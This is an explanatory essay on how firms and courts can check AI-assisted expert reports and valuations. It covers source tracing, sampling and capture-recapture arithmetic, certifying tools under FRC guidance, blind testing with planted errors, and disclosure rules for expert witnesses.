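A reviewer can misread a real source, as some of the dermatology physicians seem to have done. One precaution is to write down what the source shows before rereading the claim. Nobody seems to have tested this on expert reports, but the reasoning is the same as for analysing a crime-scene fingerprint before seeing the suspect's.

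AI can help with tracing if the task is narrow enough. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that when models answered questions about research, they overstated what related papers had established. The models recognised most of these overstatements when he separately asked them to check the papers' full texts. It is therefore probably better to ask a model "Does this clause oblige the customer to buy?" than "Is this report well sourced?"

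The model also needs the source itself. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI review systems on them. Some errors misrepresented a cited paper. In astrophysics, the researchers' own system, which had to retrieve and read cited papers, caught 46.7% of these citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning it had no such advantage, apparently because the models had already learned that literature in training.

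No model will have learned Ostrey's contracts in training, so a valuation is more like the astrophysics papers in this respect. Even on those papers, the best system missed more than half of the citation errors, so a person still needs to read the sources that matter most.

Tracing is slow mainly because the reviewer has to find the right page. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the software divides the minutes into labelled segments and cites a segment for everything in the summary. A firm could require the same of every AI-assisted draft, so that the reviewer can go straight to clause 14. But the citations cover only the clauses the tool used, so if the draft omits an expiry date, no citation will direct her to it.

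### Repeating key steps by another method

Re-performance means independently repeating a piece of work and comparing the results. The brain-imaging research suggests that a reviewer learns more by changing the method or the data than by changing only the software.

For Ostrey, she could list the cash flow year by year in a spreadsheet. To fill in year seven, she would have to ask where the money will come from after the licence ends. She could also add up the six years of cash without discounting. Starting at £1 million and growing by 2% a year, it comes to about £6.3 million. If the business is worth nothing afterwards, no sensible buyer would pay £10 million for it.

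Zubeldia and colleagues found that the same model can catch more errors when its method of checking changes. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions with and without Claude Code, a tool that let it write and run programs and open files. Without the tool, it could only read the paper. On the astrophysics papers, it caught 79% of the planted numerical errors without the tool and 91% with it. For mathematical errors, the figures were 55% and 71%. Calculating an answer is a stronger check than judging whether it looks right, but the samples were small, so the true gains could be quite different.

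Different data can still contain the same mistake. Suppose the reviewer compares Ostrey with five pump companies that buyers recently valued at £8 million to £11 million. The £10 million valuation looks reasonable, but if all five companies own their designs, the comparison repeats the assumption that the business will last.

Reviewers can also, without quite meaning to, keep choosing comparable companies until the result agrees with the draft. Choosing the companies before seeing the valuer's figure reduces this risk. Repeating the whole valuation could cost nearly as much as the original, so it makes sense to repeat only the steps that account for most of the value.

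### Checks with fixed rules

Ordinary software can redo all 40 of Ostrey's calculations, compare figures that appear more than once, and search library catalogues for every published reference. Once set up, it takes almost no time, and it checks the last report of the month as thoroughly as the first. A catalogue search would probably have flagged the invented books in Deloitte's Australian report.

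Such checks can't establish whether an assumption or formula is sensible. A 4% growth assumption would pass any reasonable limit even if it were unjustified, and a real study would pass the catalogue search even if it covered the wrong industry.

Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. A search might report a real source as missing because its title was garbled, as many titles were in the KPMG report. Unpublished contracts and interview notes won't appear in any catalogue, so a search can't confirm them. The firm needs to decide who investigates a failed check, or busy staff will learn to click past the warnings.

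Claims written in prose are harder to check because they must first be turned into calculations. Zubeldia and colleagues used LLMs for this step and ordinary software to run the calculations. The software won't make an arithmetic mistake, but the LLM may have given it the wrong calculation. A firm that buys an "automatic" checker should ask which parts follow fixed rules and which depend on a model.

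### Asking an AI model to review the report

Researchers have now tested AI reviewers much as the BMJ tested human ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, and left evidence elsewhere in each paper that contradicted the errors. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers with and without their figures.

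With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When told to check numbers against the results and claims against the figures, they found 22.2%. The table shows how detection under the ordinary request varied by type of error.

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large, text only | Pixtral-Large, with figures | Qwen2.5-VL, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
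| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither model detected the contradiction when a paper claimed that accuracy fell but its tables showed a rise. Providing the figures lowered detection overall. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway, so a mention of a chart in a review doesn't prove that the model processed it.

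The models' scores were even less useful. On a ten-point scale, human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. Given only the text, the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, and they went as high as 8.1 when they also had the figures. A firm that asks a similar model to score a valuation out of ten will probably get a high score whatever the valuation's quality. The human reviewers never saw the planted errors, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found more of them than the models did.

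Both models are well behind current ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), newer models did much better on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test across eight subjects, and Litvak reports that the best configuration found 71.6% of the errors. The BMJ's reviewers found 29% of major errors before training, but those were different errors in different papers, so the figures don't show that AI is better than people.

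Zubeldia and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two smaller models trained specifically to review papers caught less than 3%, so a specialised product isn't necessarily better.

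### Combining AI reviewers and reading their comments

The total rose to 93 when Litvak counted an error as caught if any system had caught it. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using different models. This gain is compatible with Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, because Kohli took a majority vote, which discards any objection that only one judge raises. Pooling keeps every objection, so it is the better choice for a reviewer looking for possible errors.

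Pooling also keeps every false alarm. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had their own flaws, but Litvak didn't check. Running the model cost about 30 cents per paper, far less than a reviewer's time would cost if she spent one minute on each comment.

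Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on copies of the papers without planted errors. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, but the researchers counted only definite claims of error, not vaguer criticisms.

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing. An AI reviewer given only the Ostrey report is similarly unlikely to flag a licence the report never mentions. Giving it the company's contracts should help, although Litvak notes that models in an earlier test did poorly at spotting deletions even when they had both the original and the edited document.

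Nguyen and colleagues found that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs, which is a good reason to use both, provided the human reviewer forms her own view before reading the AI's comments.

### How many errors a sample misses

A firm that traces only some of the claims needs to know what the rest may contain. Suppose 5 of Ostrey's 200 claims are false and the reviewer picks 40 at random. The chance that she picks none of the five is:

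(160 ÷ 200) × (159 ÷ 199) × (158 ÷ 198) × (157 ÷ 197) × (156 ÷ 196) = 0.32

She will therefore miss all five about 32% of the time, even if she recognises every false claim she looks at. If she recognises only 80% of them, the figure rises to about 42%. On average her sample will contain one of the five, and the chance that it contains all five is about 1 in 3,900.

To have a 95% chance of picking at least one false claim, she would need to check 90 claims. Even then, more than half of the false claims would usually be among the 110 she didn't check. Random sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether a report has many errors, but a clean sample doesn't mean the report is correct.

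Her checking time depends on how easily she can find the sources. Assuming six minutes a claim, tracing a sample of 40 takes four hours and tracing all 200 takes 20 hours. At 55 seconds a claim, with the source table already open as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, all 200 would take about three hours. Contracts are slower to read than tables, but the comparison shows how much time a firm might save by making authors link each claim to the exact page.

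### Dividing the hours by consequence

Tracing everything is expensive and random sampling treats an invoice like the discount rate. A better plan would give most of the time to claims that could change the valuation substantially. One possible division for Ostrey, with assumed times, is:

| Claims | Number | What the reviewer does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions, choices of method and the ten most important facts | 25 | Forms her own view first, then traces the claim or repeats the step by another method | 6¼ hours |
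| Calculations | 40 | Recalculates all of them with software | ½ hour |
| Other company records and market statements | 135 | Runs a software search for every published reference, then traces 30 claims at random | 3 hours |
| The whole report | 200 | Reads the comments of an AI reviewer | 1 hour |

The total is 10¾ hours, a little over half the time for tracing everything. Her checks would cover all three errors in the original example. She would compare the 4% growth rate with her own figure, look for the pump study while checking the discount rate, and test the formula by listing the cash flow year by year.

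The hard part is choosing the ten facts. Changing each number in the formula to see how far the value moves won't identify the licence's expiry date, because the date isn't in the formula. The reviewer will list it only if she has already asked what could end the business, so she should read the main contracts before deciding which claims matter.

The random sample is a precaution against choosing badly. If 5 of the 135 remaining claims are false, a sample of 30 will include none of them about 28% of the time. If she finds one, she should trace everything that came from the same document, person or AI tool. Small errors can also add up. Five errors that each raise the value by 2% would together raise it by about 10%.

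### Whether checking cancels the time that AI saves

Some professionals will object that AI is pointless if someone has to check everything it writes. Nobody seems to have published measured review times for AI-assisted expert reports, and the FRC's guidance gives no hours, so for now any comparison is hypothetical.

Suppose the valuer needs 60 hours to write the Ostrey report alone and 40 with AI, and that the firm used to spend four hours checking a sample. The plan above adds 6¾ hours of checking, so the firm still saves about 13 hours. Tracing every claim adds 16 hours, so the firm saves only four. If the reviewer's time costs twice as much as the valuer's, the plan still saves the equivalent of 6½ valuer hours, but tracing every claim costs more than AI saved.

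The objection is therefore a good argument against having a senior reviewer trace all 200 claims, but a weaker one against checking mainly the important claims. It is also weaker if a trainee does the tracing, or if the valuer records the exact page when first using a source. But if the AI tool saved only ten hours, even checking mainly the important claims would, at the higher rate, cost more than the tool saved.

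Some of the time that AI appears to save may not be a real saving. If the valuer finished early by reading an AI summary instead of the licence agreement, the hour the reviewer spends reading the agreement is work the report always needed. In the FRC's board-minutes example, auditors must still read the minutes themselves. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex tool might make that unnecessary, but decided it was too uncertain that current models could produce consistently good summaries. The tool in the example mainly helps direct the auditor's attention, and it may save little time.

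## Testing the tools and the reviewers across a firm

Suppose the Ostrey reviewer writes down a discount rate of 13% before reading the draft, then finds 12% in it. She will probably accept such a small difference. But the firm produces 40 valuations a year, and its AI tool may have suggested a rate one point too low in all of them. Each reviewer could reasonably accept the figure, and the firm would overvalue all 40 companies.

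Somebody who compared all 40 reports would be much more likely to notice. Suppose the gap between a reviewer's rate and the draft's normally has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, with neither consistently higher. Over 40 reports, the gaps should mostly cancel out, and chance alone would rarely move the average more than about half a point from zero (2 × 1.5 ÷ √40). An average gap of one point would be strong evidence of a consistent difference, although the same gap in one report means almost nothing. The comparison wouldn't show whether the tool or the reviewers were wrong, but it would give the firm a reason to find out. It works only if reviewers record their own rates before they see the draft's.

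### Certifying a tool for one task

Firms can also look for such faults before anyone relies on the tool. UK audit firms must run a quality management system that covers the technology their teams use, and many certify a tool before releasing it. The FRC's March 2026 guidance describes how they might do this for generative AI. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC calls the guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator and says it is not a response to known failures.

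The guidance assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, not in general. A valuation firm that copied this approach would test its LLM separately on summarising licence agreements and on suggesting discount rates, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The firm could define the uses more broadly and run fewer certifications, but each would need more work.

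Certification starts with the tool's inputs. If staff choose prompts from a library, the firm can check in advance that the prompts are clear and ask for the right thing. It can't do this for prompts that staff type themselves, so the FRC suggests that the output from those prompts may need more review. The firm can also check whether the documents and databases that the tool searches are complete, accurate and properly catalogued.

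Next, the firm examines how the system works. It might ask whether the tool extracts a contract's terms before judging them or does both at once, and whether it passes doubtful cases to a person. Many components come from outside suppliers who don't reveal how those components work. The firm may be able to get an independent assurance report on such a component. If it can't, it has to rely more on testing the component's output.

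The output tests should cover a wide variety of cases, including ordinary cases, edge cases, and any weaknesses the firm already suspects. For licence agreements, the edge cases might include an agreement with the expiry date in a schedule at the back, one that a later letter cut short, and one that renews automatically unless somebody objects. A person first reads each contract and records the right answer. In the FRC's example of a contract-review tool, the hypothetical firm also includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to an auditor.

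The guidance doesn't say how many tests are enough. By a common rule of thumb, a tool that makes no mistakes in n tests could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3 ÷ n. After 30 perfect summaries, the tool might still get 10% of contracts wrong, or four bad summaries for a firm that reads 40 licences a year. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 perfect summaries, and even then it holds only if the test contracts resemble the ones the firm will read.

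Good test results can also weaken later checks. The FRC accepts that reviewers may do less when a tool performs consistently well in testing, and in its contract-review example nobody checks the tool's classification of each contract. This is reasonable, since a firm that reviewed everything as before would gain little from the tool. But reviewers who check less are also less likely to catch a fault that the tests missed. A firm could limit this risk by continuing to review a few randomly chosen reports in full.

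### What a firm can't see in the model

Audit firms usually can't inspect an LLM's training data. The FRC doesn't think this rules out using LLMs, but it may affect how much testing a firm should do.

Testing a tool is only a partial substitute for inspecting its training data. If a firm could search the data, it might discover that nearly every valuation in it assumes the business will last for ever. Without the data, the firm has to think of testing the tool on a company with a limited life, and a firm that thinks of this is already less likely to make that assumption by mistake. The FRC recommends diverse test cases partly because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will do badly.

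The firm also can't tell whether the test material was in the model's training data. An LLM may summarise a well-known sample contract correctly because it was trained on that contract and several commentaries on it. The firm's own old contracts make a better test, provided it has permission to use them and nobody has published them.

### When the supplier updates the model

A certificate describes the tool as it was when tested. The FRC suggests that firms consider recertifying a tool after an update that materially changes its performance, when staff want to use it for something different, when problems appear, when standards change, or after a set period. The firm therefore needs to know when updates happen and, where possible, control when they reach staff.

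A firm should compare the old and new versions of a tool case by case, not just by their total scores. Suppose the old version got 6 of 100 test contracts wrong and the new one gets 5 wrong. The new version makes one fewer error, but 4 of its 5 errors may be on contracts that the old version handled correctly. Reviewers who have learned where the old version tends to fail would then be looking in the wrong places.

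Between certifications, the guidance suggests monitoring the quality and consistency of a tool's output, patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour. It also describes releasing a tool to a few teams before full certification. These teams often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside the AI-assisted one. Doing both takes more work than either alone, but it lets the firm compare two answers to the same question, which is about the best evidence it can get on whether the tool makes the work better or worse.

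### What the largest audit firms measured

Until recently, firms seem to have collected very little of this evidence. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms certified automated tools of all kinds, including ordinary data analytics. All six had a certification process that tested whether a tool worked as intended, although some had no formal written policy. None formally measured how their tools affected audit quality. They mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically because they needed the numbers for software licences.

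Usage figures can't show whether a tool is reliable. If a tool omits expiry dates, the firm has a bigger problem when 90% of teams use it than when 10% do, but either figure could appear on a chart of successful adoption.

Recertification was fairly informal too. Firms generally relied on the person responsible for each tool to notice changes that called for new tests. Two firms asked these people to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed, and one required recertification at least every three years. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template. The others told the FRC that they passed on this information through training and guidance, where relevant.

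The firms gave these answers in the second quarter of 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other productivity tools. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some had begun using it to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation, although inspectors had seen only limited use in the audits they examined. The FRC also announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI. That review should show whether the firms now measure more than usage.

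In December 2026 the FRC published two papers on quality management. According to *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems* (Umesh, 2026), one helps firms decide what to monitor, when, and across which audits, and what evidence would show that a safeguard is working. The papers cover quality management in general, but a firm could ask the same questions about an LLM.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

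A firm can't tell from ordinary reports how good its reviewers are, because nobody knows how many errors each report contained. It can solve part of this problem by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, as the BMJ trials did. It can also use the results to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed, a method Harlan Mills of IBM proposed for computer programs in the early 1970s.

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors across a batch of draft valuations. The reviewers find 15 of them, or 75%, and they also find 9 real errors. If they are equally good at finding real errors, those 9 are about 75% of the total:

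real errors ≈ 9 ÷ (15 ÷ 20) = 12

About three real errors are therefore still in the drafts. This estimate is rough because 20 planted errors are too few to measure the reviewers' success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which would put the total number of real errors, including the 9 already found, between 10 and 18. Chance also affected how many real errors the reviewers found, which widens the range further.

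If the reviewers had found 150 of 200 planted errors, the plausible range for their success rate would narrow to between 68% and 81%, and the estimated number of real errors to between 11 and 13. Two hundred planted errors would be too many for a single valuation, but a firm could spread them over dozens of reports in a year. The result would describe the firm's reviewers on average, so it wouldn't show how many errors remain in any one report.

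The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In the experiment with emissions tables, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules. If a firm plants swapped digits and its reviewers find 9 real errors, it will estimate a total of about 11 and conclude that they missed two. If the real errors were all of the harder kind, the total was probably about 29, and the reviewers missed about 20.

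The firm can make planted errors realistic by reusing mistakes that its own tool has made. The certification tests will have produced some, such as an invented source or a summary that omits an expiry date, written in the tool's usual confident prose. The firm should also calculate reviewers' success rate separately for each type of error. A reviewer who finds 9 of 10 invented sources and 1 of 10 omissions averages 50%, but that figure doesn't help the firm decide what to change.

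Planting errors in live reports is risky, because any the reviewer misses could reach the client. Somebody outside the team would have to keep a list and remove every planted error before sign-off. It is safer to take a finished job, change the names and present it as new, although reviewers may recognise it or search for the company and find nothing.

### Blind tests at a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has shown that an organisation can run such tests routinely. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff invent cases and mix them with real ones, without most analysts knowing which are tests. The staff make up a suspect, choose a Houston address from an online map, and submit evidence such as blood with a known alcohol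 content.

Secrecy matters because people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms*, another paper on the Houston programme, also warns that declared tests may exaggerate accuracy. A firm that announces a "review quality week" would probably have the same problem.

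Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 test cases and completed 901. Its quality staff rated every completed case satisfactory. Analysts spotted 51 of the tests, or about 6% excluding 40 firearms cases in which they already knew they were being checked. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. An analyst who guesses wrong pays a dollar, and one who spots a test gets a Starbucks gift card and explains what gave it away.

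The laboratory's perfect score is more convincing in toxicology than in digital forensics. Toxicology had no failures in 381 cases, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.8%. Digital forensics had none in only 10 cases, so its rate could still be as high as 26%.

The laboratory rated a case "satisfactory" even when a computer search of the fingerprint database failed to list the right person, presumably because the examiner couldn't have picked someone who wasn't on the list. That is fair to the examiner, but it leaves out the software's failure. A firm that wants to measure tool-driven error should count the tool's misses together with the reviewer's, since both harm the client.

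Examiners can also avoid errors by declining to answer. By June 2021 the firearms section had completed 51 test cases without an unsatisfactory result, but its examiners had called the evidence inconclusive in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Similarly, a reviewer who writes "please confirm" beside every footnote has technically questioned the invented pump study. The firm should decide before the test whether that counts as finding it.

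Some test cases should contain no errors. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, a paper on the laboratory's toxicology tests, 89 of the 317 blind samples contained no alcohol, so the tests could also detect false positives. A firm could include a few error-free reports for the same reason, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise appear to perform perfectly by catching every planted error.

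The tests were useful even without a failure. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drugs package, so the laboratory added a third check. In another, an analyst captured only part of some text messages from a phone, so the laboratory rewrote the instructions.

By 2018, the laboratory aimed for tests to make up about 5% of each section's work. Supplies for the toxicology tests cost about $29,000 that year, but most other sections spent very little on supplies. Labour was the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff, which is more than a small valuation firm could afford. The programme was still running in 2025, with separate targets for each section, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026).

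### False weapons in airport scanners

Airports plant fake threats for a second reason, to keep screeners alert. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a screener could work for years without seeing one, and people who seldom find anything search less well. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require it and that employers also use the results to identify screeners who miss too much.

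They also warn that some of the images look unrealistic, for example because the projection leaves visible flaws or puts a weapon where it couldn't be. Screeners might then learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Similarly, reviewers could notice a planted error because it uses a different font or contradicts the next sentence.

Adding a projected weapon takes almost no time, and the system can immediately show the screener whether the threat was real. Planting a believable error in a valuation takes much longer, so a firm could not test its reviewers as often. Nobody seems to have tested whether occasional planted errors make reviewers of expert reports more alert to real ones.

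### Estimating errors from two reviewers

A firm can also estimate how many errors remain in a report without planting any, if two reviewers read it separately. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

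For errors, n1 is the number the first reviewer finds, n2 is the number the second finds, and m is the number they both find. The estimated total is:

N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. With such small numbers, the true total could plausibly be from 16 to about 25.

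The formula assumes that whether one reviewer finds an error does not affect the other's chance of finding it. This assumption will probably fail if both reviewers use the same AI model to look for errors. Suppose the report really contains 20 errors and the reviewers still find 12 and 10, but now have 8 in common.

| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers with a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors both reviewers find | 6 | 8 |
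| Different errors found in total | 16 | 14 |
| Estimated number of errors | 20 | 15 |
| Errors that seem to remain | 4 | 1 |
| Errors that really remain | 4 | 6 |

The shared model leaves more errors in the report while making it look as if fewer remain. A partner who sees that two reviewers largely agree and that only one error seems likely to remain may feel ready to sign when six are still in the report. A moderate correlation is enough to cause this, since an overlap of 8 instead of 6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 in the shared-error formula.

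People can cause the same problem without AI, because some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Software engineers have used capture–recapture on reviews of computer code since the early 1990s, and their estimates have often been too low. The estimate can instead be too high if reviewers divide the work. If one concentrates on the contracts and the other on the calculations, they may both find only 2 of the same errors, and the formula would give a total of 60.

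The method also can't count an error that neither reviewer had any chance of finding. If the valuer never obtained Ostrey's licence agreement and neither reviewer asked for it, the missing expiry date won't affect the overlap. It is therefore safest to treat the estimate as a minimum and to choose reviewers who work differently, such as one who uses an AI tool and one who starts from the original documents.

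A firm can use planted errors to test whether two reviewers are independent. If one finds 12 of 20 planted errors and the other finds 10, they should have about 6 in common if they are independent. An overlap of 8 in one batch could be luck, but if the overlap is consistently too high, the firm will know not to trust its capture–recapture estimates. The overlap also measures how correlated the reviewers' errors are on the firm's own work.

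### Records that make a recall possible

Suppose the firm discovers in September that one version of its AI tool left expiry dates out of long contracts. The firm has issued 400 reports of all kinds this year and needs to know which ones to check.

If the firm kept no record of AI use, it has to check all 400 reports. If it recorded which reports used the tool to summarise contracts, it might have 120 to check. If it also recorded the tool's version, and the faulty version was in use only from 3 March to 20 April, it might have 14. At an hour per report, these records would cut the work from 400 hours to 14.

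A useful record would include the tool, the exact model and version, the date, the task, the prompt, the documents the author supplied and the model's answer. It should also show which claims in the report came from that answer. The firm should keep the answer because it may not be able to reproduce it later, especially once the supplier has withdrawn the model. The record will contain confidential material, so the firm has to protect it like the rest of the client's file.

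Suppliers often offer the latest version of a model under a name that stays the same when the model changes. If the firm records only that name, it won't know which version it used for a given report. It should ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one, or at least for the date of every change.

In audit, the firm can keep much of this information centrally. According to the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), the file for an individual audit must document the use of an AI tool, but needn't include everything the firm recorded about developing and operating it. This avoids copying the same technical papers into thousands of files, but a recall would work only if the firm could match each file to the version of the tool in use at the time. The 2025 review of the largest firms found that most had a central list of approved tools showing the current version. Such a list can't identify the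 version used for an old report unless the firm also keeps the earlier lists.

Firms also need to know when staff use unapproved tools. The six firms generally didn't monitor whether teams used only authorised, current tools, and relied instead on controls such as blocking unapproved downloads and removing old software remotely. Those controls wouldn't necessarily stop someone from pasting a contract into a chatbot on a personal phone, and any recall would miss a report written that way.

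Once the firm has found the affected reports, someone has to correct them and tell the people who relied on them, who may already have acted. If one of the 14 is the Ostrey valuation, the co-owner may have paid for the shares and the bank may have lent him the money. A recall can't undo the sale, but the bank could learn from it that its loan is riskier than it thought.

### Sharing errors between firms

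Some faults are too rare for one firm to recognise. Suppose a tool leaves the expiry date out of one in 200 licence summaries. A firm that produces 40 a year would see the fault about once every five years, and would probably blame bad luck or a careless valuer. Fifty such firms would together see about ten cases a year. Even if they reported only three, someone who read all three reports would have good reason to suspect the tool.

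Structural engineers already share their mistakes in this way. CROSS, which now stands for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, began in the UK in 2005. Engineers and others send it accounts of collapses, near misses and design errors. Its staff know who sent each report, so they can ask questions, but they remove names and other identifying details before publishing it. A panel of experts adds comments, and anyone can read the result. Aviation has had similar schemes since the 1970s.

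Many organisations may depend on a faulty AI model without knowing that it is faulty, just as they may depend on a weak building material. In 2018, part of a school roof in Kent collapsed one weekend while the building was empty. The roof contained RAAC, a lightweight concrete that builders had used in British public buildings for decades. The safety committee that worked with CROSS issued a warning about RAAC in 2019, but in 2023 the government still had to tell more than 100 schools in England to close all or part of their buildings. Publishing a warning therefore doesn't ensure that people act on it.

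No comparable scheme seems to exist for AI errors in valuations or audits. The AI Incident Database, which lists the KPMG report, relies heavily on cases that are already public. A confidential scheme could also collect the errors that reviewers caught in time. Each entry would need to list the tool and its version, the task, the error and how someone found it, but not the client's name.

Firms would have reasons not to report AI errors. Reporting one might breach a client's confidence, and a lawyer could use the report as evidence of negligence if the firm had already issued the faulty work. Removing names may not be enough protection when only one British company makes a particular pump. CROSS depends on engineers trusting it to keep their identities secret, and a scheme for AI errors would have to earn the same trust.

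The number of entries wouldn't measure how often a tool fails, because a widely used tool would generate more reports than a rarely used one with a worse fault. But three similar reports would be enough for other firms to add the case they describe to their certification tests. The supplier should also receive the reports, since it may be able to correct the model for every firm at once.

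## Disclosure of AI use and scrutiny by courts and outsiders

A firm's record of which model supplied which claim helps no one else unless the firm discloses it. The bank that lends against Ostrey Pumps can't ask about an AI summary it doesn't know exists, and an opposing expert can't notice that both sides used the same model. Courts, professional bodies and clients are now deciding how much authors should have to disclose.

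### What experts in England may have to declare

The Civil Justice Council published its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026. It makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. One would require experts to declare when AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of their reports, in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence.

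The Civil Justice Council's interim report treats experts differently from witnesses of fact, who tell the court what they saw or did. Witnesses of fact should use their own words, so they would have to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. The council reasoned that an expert's evidence may properly include AI-generated material, as long as the expert identifies and explains it. It also worried that undisclosed AI use could undermine the "level playing field" between opposing experts.

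In February the council proposed that experts name the AI tools they used, except for administrative tasks such as transcription and spell checking. It now seems to want less disclosure. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the High Court judge who was deputy chair of the working group, expects experts to describe their method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose, but to name the tool only "exceptionally" (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

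The interim report said that naming the tool would let a court confirm that it was recognised and trusted, but might also suggest that responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the tool. The argument against naming it is weak for experts, because they already have to name anyone who carried out a test they rely on, and nobody thinks this relieves them of responsibility.

The word "influenced" in the proposed declaration for experts may also cause trouble. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern that even routine preparation and research could count as influencing a witness's evidence.

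At Ostrey, an AI summary that left out the licence's expiry date could more than double the valuation, even though it might contribute no sentence to the report. The interim report found it "difficult to see" why experts should necessarily disclose using AI for research or to extract material from large sets of documents. A valuer who took that view would declare a harmless paragraph that AI had drafted, but not the summary. Under the final wording, the valuer should probably declare both, but the new guidance will need to make this clear.

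### Why lawyers' arguments are different

Lawyers would not have to make a similar declaration about statements of case, which set out a side's claims, or skeleton arguments, which summarise its legal case. The council thought it enough that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for each document. Lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court, and a judge can respond to invented cases by publicly criticising the lawyers, making them pay costs or referring them to their regulator. In serious cases the judge can start contempt proceedings or call in the police.

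The council also had a practical reason to avoid a compulsory statement about AI use. Developers are building AI into ordinary legal software, so lawyers may soon find it hard to say when they have used it. Requiring a statement could delay the case with arguments about which uses count. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, reports that the council also decided against making parties apply for permission to use AI.

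A court relies on an expert's report as evidence, and a judge can't look up how a valuer arrived at a discount rate of 12% the way they can look up every case in a skeleton argument. This is a stronger reason than personal responsibility, which can't be the whole explanation because experts also sign their reports and many have regulators of their own.

Some courts elsewhere demand more. A federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires lawyers who use generative AI to identify the tool, explain how they used it, mark the passages it generated and certify that they have checked every citation. In New South Wales, experts need the Supreme Court's permission to use generative AI to draft any part of their reports. They must tell the court which program and version they want to use, and keep a record that includes any relevant prompts. Opposing experts would learn far more from this record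 than from the declaration Mrs Justice Smith described.

### What remains to be enacted

The council is advisory, so its proposals are not yet binding. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to amend the rules for experts and draft a new practice direction to supplement them. The 2014 guidance on instructing experts would also need revising. The proposals may have a good chance of adoption because, as Legal Futures noted, the working group's chair, Sir Colin Birss, was about to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, when the report came out.

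Even then, the declaration would apply only to civil cases in England and Wales. Family courts have separate rules. An ordinary audit or the private valuation of Ostrey would need the declaration only if it became expert evidence in a dispute.

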